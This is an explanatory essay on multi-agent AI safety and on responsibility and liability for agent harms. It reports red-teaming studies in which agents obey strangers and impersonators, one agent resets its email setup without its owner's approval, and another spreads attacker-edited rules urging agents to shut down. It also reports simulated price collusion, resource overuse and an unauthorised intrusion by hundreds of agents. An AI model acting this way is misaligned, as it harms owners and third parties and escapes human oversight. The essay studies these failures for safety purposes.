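When a mistake would be hard to undo, an agent can wait for others to agree before acting. Suppose three agents vote on each deletion of a folder. Each wrongly approves 10% of harmful deletions and wrongly rejects 10% of harmless ones, independently of the others. If a majority must approve, 2.8% of harmful deletions go ahead and the team blocks 2.8% of harmless ones. If all three must approve, only 0.1% of harmful deletions go ahead, but the team blocks 27.1% of harmless ones.

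With 1,000 harmless deletions a day, that would leave 271 for a person to review, and the backlog could become a problem. Requiring unanimity therefore makes sense for deleting a customer's only backup but not for removing temporary files. If the agents share a fault that makes all of them approve the same 5% of harmful deletions, at least 5% will go ahead even when every agent must agree. The team needs a check without that fault to catch those deletions, or a copy of the folder to reverse them.

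## Do language-model agents grow more careful when others are unreliable?

A designer can instruct a team's agents to check one another's work. Without that instruction, the team's safety depends on what each agent does by default.

A direct test would pair an agent with partners whose work is right 99%, 90% and 60% of the time, and count how often the agent checks each one. An agent that adjusts its caution would check the least reliable partner most. The experiments in this section, most of which are simulations, are less direct and show how agents respond to unclear instructions, confident majorities, supposed experts and shared limits. One study gave agents real email accounts and chat, but people were trying to trick them and nobody counted how often the agents failed.

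### Unclear instructions

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave teams of simulated agents ambiguous requests. In one travel request, several places shared the destination's name. The planning agent picked one without asking and passed its itinerary to four booking agents. In a trading request, the customer didn't specify whether to buy or sell, and the agents placed a buy order.

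The experiment used four such requests and ran each three times. The first agent in the team never asked the customer what they meant. Later agents didn't ask either, even when they had enough information to notice the problem. But the same model, GPT-4o, did ask when it received requests directly, without a team.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that working in a team suppresses the model's ability to ask. However, the planning agent was also told to turn a request into an itinerary, and that instruction may discourage questions even without other agents. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the planner's instructions and remove the booking agents. If the planner still didn't ask, rewriting its instructions would probably help more than reorganising the team. None of the agents were told to ask when in doubt, so adding that instruction would be an obvious change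 to try first.

Another option is to show every agent the customer's original request, so that more of them can spot an ambiguity. However, in a separate experiment, three agents writing parts of a market report for a coffee shop duplicated more of one another's work when they could read the customer's request as well as their own assignments.

Agents can also follow a clear instruction for too long. In another simulation, an investor told a trading team never to sell, and the news about the shares then got steadily worse. The team's main goal was to protect the investor's money, which took priority over obeying the instruction. In 12 runs of this and similar scenarios, only one team changed course early. Some others changed course only after a drastic event, such as a halt in trading, and by then they had already lost money.

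The models named in these experiments, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may ask more questions.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study of six agents in early 2026. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account, a lasting memory and the ability to run commands. The agents could talk to people and one another on Discord, a chat service. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. They wanted to find out what could go wrong, so the results don't show how often failures would happen.

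The agents often asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. But they also carried out most requests from strangers, as long as the requests did not look harmful. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents could handle well-defined tasks but could not reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. They also cite Ambig-SWE, a coding test in which agents rarely asked for clarification when instructions were vague.

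Sometimes an agent asked for confirmation before a drastic step, but asked the wrong person. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash wanted it to delete an email that mentioned a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered to reset its whole email setup. It asked the researcher to confirm and then went ahead without asking its owner, who had to reinstall the email software. The email was still on the provider's server.

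### Warnings between agents

In the clearest example of an agent becoming more cautious, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Later, their owner reminded them to answer their emails, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira asked the owner which of them had handled the request correctly, then wrote that it would refuse such requests from the researcher in future.

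This is encouraging because nobody had told the two agents to compare notes, but a later refusal would be much better evidence than a promise. In another case, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding to a conversation, but kept responding.

Doug and Mira also resisted a researcher who emailed them claiming to be their owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Each agent treated the other's refusal as confirmation that it was right. But both had checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the impostor had supposedly taken over. Because they relied on the same check, their agreement added very little evidence. They happened to be right, but an owner who had really lost the account could not have convinced them.

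An agent's suspicion may also not carry over from one conversation to the next. In one channel, Ash refused a researcher who posed as its owner, but it accepted the same false name in a new private channel, where it had no record of the first attempt.

Agents can pass on harmful instructions as well as warnings. One researcher persuaded an agent, Ash, to follow rules for the chat server kept in a document the researcher could edit. After the researcher added harmful rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. In a different test, an agent refused to post a fake system update containing harmful instructions for other agents, and it kept refusing when the researcher tried other approaches.

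Agents that are willing to warn others can also spread false alarms. Inspired by Doug's warning, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, described an invented emergency involving a dangerous man, and told Ash to spread the word. Ash emailed its contacts within minutes. A warning from another agent is therefore a reason to check whether the danger is real.

### Following a majority or an expert

In another simulation by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, ten agents investigated a false news story over five rounds, and an eleventh summarised their findings and gave a verdict. Seven agents searched popular outlets, which had spread the story, and three searched specialist sources, which had corrected it. In six of ten runs, the final verdict was that the story was true.

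Following a majority is sometimes reasonable. Suppose each agent is right 60% of the time, and the story is initially as likely to be true as false. If seven agents independently report that it is true and three that it is false, the chance that it is true is 84%. But if all seven relied on the same article, they count as one source against three, and the chance falls to 31%. A careful summariser would find out where the reports came from before counting them.

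A simulated debate about an overheating phone shows that deferring to a majority can help as well as harm. The right remedy was a software fix, which the engineers favoured. The analysts, who had read thousands of customer reviews, wanted to slow down the processor. A moderator decided between them, and each arrangement of the debate ran four times. When the moderator initially favoured the software fix but faced seven analysts and three engineers, it switched to slowing the processor in all four runs. When it initially favoured slowing the processor but faced seven engineers and three analysts, it switched to the software fix in three runs.

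Calling an agent an expert can have an even stronger effect. In a medical simulation, five agents worked in turn on a treatment plan. The second proposed a plan that followed medical guidelines, but the third played a biased senior doctor and proposed a wrong one. The fourth checked the plans for problems such as allergies, and the fifth made the final choice.

The final plan was right in all ten runs. The experimenters then told the last two agents that the senior doctor was highly experienced, and the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though the instructions also included a warning that authorities may be wrong.

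Every run used the same clinical information, so the result doesn't show how often the label would mislead agents in other cases. The fourth agent's instructions also limited it to procedural checks, so only the fifth was in a good position to overrule the doctor.

### Leaving it to somebody else

Agents may notice a problem and do nothing about it. On the Discord server, the agent Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene. Flux sorted out the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

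In a simulation by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, three agents had five rounds to divide up a three-step project, which would fail unless an agent claimed each step. In the most unequal version, two of the steps earned a fifth of the other step's reward for the same time. The project failed in all three runs because the agents left the low-reward steps to one another. But the researchers had instructed the agents to seek rewards, so this is weak evidence about what agents do without that instruction.

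In a warehouse simulation, an agent did take on its partner's work. One agent picked items from shelves, and a faster one packed them and lost points whenever it was idle. As the packer, Gemini 2.5 Flash started picking items too in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did. The paper counts this as a failure because the packer left its assigned role, but it could also be a sensible way to help a slow partner. The packer gained points by helping, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have helped at its own expense.

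Restraint is hardest when an agent benefits from taking more than its share. In another simulation, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. In each round, each agent requested between 2 and 8 units. If the requests exceeded 20 in total, the server reduced them all:

$$\text{units received} = \text{units requested} \times \left(\frac{20}{\text{total requested}}\right)^2$$

If all five agents request 4 units, each receives 4. If one requests 8 while the others request 4, it receives about 5.6 and they receive about 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each receives 2. Under this rule, an agent always receives more by requesting more, whatever the others do, so they all end up worse off if each acts only in its own interest.

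The experimenters told the agents to put their own work first, to put avoiding the reduction first, or to aim for both. The last two instructions helped, but the agents still requested too much in total. Some kept their requests high and left the others to cut back. For this server, a limit of 4 units per agent would work better than asking for restraint.

The live study had a similar problem with shared resources. A researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, and Ash started two background programs with no end point. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that resources would be wasted and the programs would be hard to stop, but it left the two programs running.

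### What developers ask for and what agents do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company intends its models to behave. Such documents help readers judge whether an agent did what its developer wanted, but they can't show how often it does. Doug refused to move the file and Mira moved it, although both ran on the same Claude model and were therefore covered by the same published guidance. Something else must have made the difference, such as their earlier conversations or chance.

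Task-specific instructions also have mixed effects. In the server simulation, telling agents not to overload the system reduced overloading. In the medical simulation, a note that authorities may be wrong did not stop the last two agents from following the supposed expert.

According to Shapira and colleagues, part of the difficulty is that a language model receives its instructions and everything it reads as one stream of text. Telling the model to obey only its owner doesn't give it a reliable way to identify the owner. Software outside the model can help. For example, Discord gives every account a permanent ID, which Ash used to catch the impostor in the first channel.

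Human approval also has to come from the right person. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2023 list of safe practices by Shavit and colleagues, which includes human approval for high-stakes decisions. Ash got human approval before resetting its email, but the software should have required the owner's approval.

### Do safe agents make a safe group?

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

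Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, had already argued that developers need to make sure agents understand one another and act coherently as a group, in addition to making each agent behave well. In one example, automated vehicles receive an alert to "slow down due to road conditions". If one car slows to 30 km/h and the car behind it slows to 60, both have obeyed the alert, but the second may hit the first.

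This is a good argument against testing agents only one at a time. But a group can agree on the wrong answer, as the medical agents did. Hu and colleagues recognise this danger and also want systems to measure uncertainty and keep humans involved. They argue for this approach in a position paper and do not test whether it makes groups safer.

In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) agree that "safe agents can fail together". But they caution that a failure in a group isn't necessarily caused by the agents' interaction. A researcher can test this by removing the interaction and checking whether the failure remains.

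Some of the failures above would probably pass this test and others would not. Ash carried out strangers' requests without help from other agents, so that failure would remain if Ash were alone. When Ash shared the harmful rules with another agent, the interaction spread an existing problem. The server overload appears only when the agents' requests are combined, because no single agent could request more than 8 of the 20 units.

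Yang and colleagues also describe failures that are possible only in a group, such as collusion. In one of Huang, Jiang and colleagues' simulations, three sellers offered identical goods that cost them 10 each, and the cheapest seller won the sale. Nobody told them to cooperate, but in 4 of 15 runs their prices kept rising or stayed high, which a test of one seller alone could not have shown.

The claim that safe agents make a safe group is true in a limited sense. If every agent refuses to delete a certain folder in all circumstances, the group won't delete it. But a test of one agent covers only some circumstances. An agent may refuse a stranger's request to delete the folder, then comply when another agent reports that the owner has approved it. A rule about deleting folders also doesn't prevent an overload, where the harm comes from the agents' combined activity.

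Interaction can also make a group safer. Without Doug's warning, Mira might have kept moving files for the researcher. Yang and colleagues note that the same arrangement of agents can increase or reduce risk, depending on the models, their roles and what needs protecting.

Under RSS, rules for individual cars make the whole group safe, as long as every car obeys them. Similar rules for language-model agents would be far harder to define, because they would have to cover any message an agent might send and any command it might run, instead of speed and distance.

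## Who answers when precautions fail?

No set of rules can cover every message an agent might send, so some precautions will fail. People will then want to know which agent could have prevented the harm and who should pay for it. The answers can differ, because a program that could have prevented the harm can't pay for it.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Under the usual *counterfactual* test, an agent is responsible for a harm if the harm would have been avoided had the agent acted differently. A software agent that deletes the only copy of a folder is therefore responsible for the loss. But suppose three agents vote on the deletion, two approvals are enough, and all three approve. If any one of them had refused, the other two approvals would still have been enough to delete the folder, so none of the agents is responsible under this test.

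Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), solve this by counting the fewest other things that would have had to change before the agent's choice mattered. If that number is $N$, the agent's *degree of responsibility* is $1/(N+1)$. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so $N$ is zero and each has a degree of 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have had to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the folder example, one other agent would have had to refuse first, so each agent has a degree of 1/2.

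The degree does not measure carelessness. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy has a degree of 1/2 and Billy has zero, although they did the same thing.

### What the agent could have known

A degree of responsibility also ignores what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected from what it believed before acting. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the formal definition, which amounts to

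$$\text{blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s)\, r(s)$$

where $\Pr(s)$ is the probability the agent gave to situation $s$, and $r(s)$ is its degree of responsibility in that situation. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

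Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They point out that what he *should* have known may matter more in law than what he knew, as it does when a driver relies on others to be careful. Under the same standard, a manufacturer that never tests its cameras in fog would be judged by what proper testing would have revealed.

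Even when it is based on the right beliefs, a degree of blame doesn't settle whether an agent acted recklessly. If a car speeds past a wall with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a hidden cyclist, its degree of blame is 0.001. Most people would still call that reckless if slowing down would have taken three seconds. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) that these definitions also ignore how good or bad the outcomes are.

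### Two cars in the snow

An agent's responsibility should also depend on what it was able to do. Mu and Najib (2026) use game theory to account for this in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. In their example, two automated cars approach a junction in snow. If neither brakes, they crash. Even if it brakes, the first car has a 20% chance of sliding into the junction, and the second has a 60% chance. If both brake, they crash only if both slide, which happens 12% of the time.

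When neither car brakes, each car's share of responsibility is the average amount it adds to the risk when the cars switch from braking to not braking one at a time, taken over both possible orders. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. If the first car switches first, the risk rises from 12% to 60%, and the second car then raises it to 100%. If the second car switches first, the risk rises from 12% to 20%, and the first car then raises it to 100%. The first car therefore adds either 48 or 80 percentage points and the second adds either 40 or 8, so their shares are 0.64 and 0.24.

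The two shares add up to 0.88 because the cars could not have removed the last 12% of the risk by braking. The same method gives the shares for the other combinations:

| Who brakes | Chance of a crash | First car's share | Second car's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only the second car | 60% | 0.48 | 0 |
| Only the first car | 20% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both | 12% | 0 | 0 |

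A car that brakes has no share of the responsibility for a crash, even if it slides. If it doesn't brake, its share is larger when the other car doesn't brake either, so the other car's failure to brake is no excuse.

The first car has the larger share when neither brakes because it had the better chance of stopping. If the second car could always stop, the shares would be 0.4 and 0.6 instead.

This is reasonable if nobody can change a car's abilities. But suppose the second car slides because its owner never replaced the tyres. With good tyres, its share for the same failure to brake could rise from 0.24 to 0.6, so neglecting the tyres would make the owner appear less responsible. Avoiding this requires including the owner's earlier decision to send the car out on worn tyres, so somebody has to decide how far back the calculation should go.

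### When responsibility becomes part of an agent's goal

Mu and Najib also consider agents that try to avoid responsibility. Each agent's score is its ordinary payoff minus a weight times its share of responsibility. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can raise its score by changing its own strategy alone. They report that, with a weight of 10, the first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625.

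These two figures are hard to interpret because the formulas behind them give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the shares of 0.64 and 0.24 in the earlier example.

The shares in the table illustrate this more simply. Suppose a car loses 1 point for the delay when it brakes, the weight is 10, and nothing else affects the cars' choices. Braking reduces the first car's responsibility by at least 4.8 points, so it brakes whatever the other does. Braking would then reduce the second car's responsibility by only 0.8 points, so it drives on, and the chance of a crash is 20%. With a weight of 20, the reduction would be 1.6 points, so both cars would brake and the chance would fall to 12%. Giving agents a reason to avoid responsibility may therefore make only the more capable agent careful, unless the weight is high enough.

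### An early test on three crashes

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, applied a similar calculation to three simulated crashes. They took the scenarios from NHTSA's catalogue of common pre-crash situations and divided each road into 8 to 12 squares. For each moment before the crash, their program calculated how likely a crash would have been if some of the vehicles had switched to their safest action. It then computed Shapley values and scaled them to sum to one.

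| Crash | Shares of responsibility |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian who is standing still, while a second car drives alongside | First car 1, second car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with a third vehicle nearby | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, third vehicle 0 |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station collides with a truck on the highway | SUV 1, truck 0 |

Most people would probably agree with the first result. In the third, the truck's share is zero because the model included no alternative to driving on, although a real truck can usually brake. As Halpern explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the degree of responsibility depends on which alternatives the model includes.

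The equal split in the second crash ignores right of way. A court would probably put most of the fault on the driver who turned across the motorcycle's path. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the law and ordinary driving conventions and doesn't cover pile-ups. They also assumed that vehicles always move as intended, which rules out skidding on snow. They did not compare the shares with crash investigators' findings, so the test shows only that a program can calculate such shares.

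The calculation also becomes slow as vehicles are added, because the number of possible groups doubles with each one and passes a million at 20 vehicles. Niu and colleagues propose a shortcut that first discards any vehicle that could not, on its own, have reduced the risk much by acting differently. But in the folder example, no agent could have prevented the deletion on its own, so the shortcut would discard all three.

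The model of the two cars in snow allows for brake failure, which Niu and colleagues left out. Other recent work focuses less on calculating shares of blame. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose that agents should be able to explain their conduct to one another and demand explanations. One agent would report what it did, and another would question it and reach a judgement, which could lead to a correction, a change of plan or a penalty. If a warehouse robot blocks an aisle because it has an old map, sending it a new map helps more than working out its share of the blame.

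Cranefield and Oren mention research suggesting that people who expect to justify themselves become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. They think rational software agents should not have this problem. That seems too optimistic, because an agent that loses points when it is held responsible has a similar reason to avoid even risks worth taking.

### Who pays for what an agent does?

An agent that loses points in a calculation still can't compensate an injured person. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) examine who might have to pay under US law when an agent built on a language model causes harm. They treat whoever gives the agent its task as its *principal*, much as an employer is the principal of an employee. Attempts to have courts recognise an AI system as a separate legal entity have failed, and Gabison and Xian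 expect future attempts to fail too.

The company that supplies the agent may be liable. A court usually applies strict liability to harm caused by a defect if it treats the software as a product, and a negligence rule if it treats the software as a service. Software resembles both, so the classification depends on the case.

A business that puts the agent to work can be liable on three other grounds:

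- **Negligent selection:** it chose the agent without reasonable checks, and somebody was harmed as a result.
- **Negligent supervision:** it did not monitor the agent properly. An agent that orders building materials for a library needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.
- **Vicarious liability:** it answers for harm the agent causes while doing its job, even if the business itself was careful. This usually requires the business to have enough control over the agent, so it doesn't normally apply to independent contractors.

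Users can also have their own duties. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and continued to defend them when the judge asked for copies. The judge penalised the lawyers and their firm, but not OpenAI, because the lawyers had a duty to give the court accurate information.

Deciding who should pay is harder when agents hire other agents. In a hypothetical case from Gabison and Xian, a man pays a company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. The company's agent arranges the flight and the final drone delivery with the agents of two other companies, without any human involvement. The drone malfunctions and drops the cake on a woman, who sues the customer and all three companies. The drone company is the obvious one to pay. The company whose agent chose the drone company may also be liable if it did not check the drone company's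 record. The customer had little chance to prevent the accident.

Gabison and Xian point out that if the company with the coordinating agent had to pay for everything, the suppliers of the other agents would have no incentive to improve them. A court could instead divide the loss according to how much each company contributed to it, but those contributions are difficult to estimate. When a court can't separate the causes, it can impose *joint and several liability*, which makes each company liable for the full harm.

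Gabison and Xian limited their analysis to systems of up to tens of agents because they did not expect systems of a hundred or more to become practical soon. A year later, about 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. But all of them belonged to OpenAI, so it is easier to say who should answer for them than for the three agents that delivered the cake.

### Which controls can one organisation apply alone?

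Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 study, similarly focus on how many organisations are involved. They identify who can apply each kind of control in the three settings they distinguish:

| Setting | What one organisation can do alone | What needs joint action |
|---|---|---|
| It governs every agent | Set every agent's goals and permissions, and monitor and test the whole system | Research on open problems, such as how to test groups of agents |
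| Several organisations follow agreed rules | Control and monitor its own agents | Common rules and shared infrastructure, such as logs |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Limit what its agents may do, and verify every interaction | Voluntary standards and public infrastructure, such as identity registries |

Some of these controls are familiar from human organisations. For example, a company can require one agent to prepare a payment and another to approve it, but it can't require this of a supplier's agents unless the supplier agrees. Other methods don't transfer to software. Reid and colleagues point out that threats of dismissal or liability don't work on agents that may exist only briefly, so the pressure has to be put on the organisations behind them.

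A shared log matters because it provides evidence for the counterfactual test. Suppose a shop's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent and orders 1,000 lamps instead of 100. The shop's records contain the messages its agent received, but not why the supplier's agent sent them or what else it could have done, so the shop can't tell whether the supplier's agent could have prevented the mistake. Reid and colleagues warn that even with complete logs, some failures have no single faulty step, because they arise from how the agents interact.

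An organisation chooses whether its agents deal with other companies' agents, which it can't control. If a shop lets its agent place large orders with unknown suppliers without approval, the shop should answer for that decision even if a supplier's agent made the mistake.

### Can everyone escape by sharing the responsibility?

Dividing responsibility among many agents may let each of them escape it. In an election won 1001–0, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/501. If a harmful decision passes through ten companies' agents, each company can similarly blame the other nine.

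One reply is that shares of responsibility don't have to add up to one. In the 6–5 election, the six voters in the majority each have a degree of responsibility of 1, for a total of six. Halpern writes that this measure "does not act like probability at all". Another person's responsibility reduces mine only if it makes my choice less decisive.

In the U-turn crash, either the car or the motorcycle could have avoided the collision alone. Niu and colleagues gave each a 0.5 share of responsibility because they scaled the shares to add up to one. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

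But this reply doesn't work when more agents contribute to a harm than are needed to cause it. Suppose 100 agents send requests to a server that crashes if at least 51 do so. For one agent's request to be decisive, 49 others would have had to hold back, so each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/50. A system could avoid this problem by limiting how many requests each agent may send. An agent that exceeded its limit would break a rule, whether or not its request was decisive.

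Designers can also make each agent's choice decisive. In the folder example, requiring all three approvals raises each agent's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1, because any one of them could then have stopped the deletion.

A victim who loses $100,000 should not collect $600,000 by recovering the full loss from each of six companies. Under joint and several liability, each company is liable to the victim for the whole loss, but the victim can collect it only once. A company that pays can then try to recover part of the money from the others.

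The drawback is that a company with a small part in the harm may have to pay for everything if the others are bankrupt or can't be traced. On the open internet, where an agent's owner may be unknown, the organisations that identify themselves would pay most often, which gives the rest a reason to stay anonymous. An organisation can protect itself by refusing to deal with agents whose owners it can't identify, but it can't create a registry that everyone else will use.
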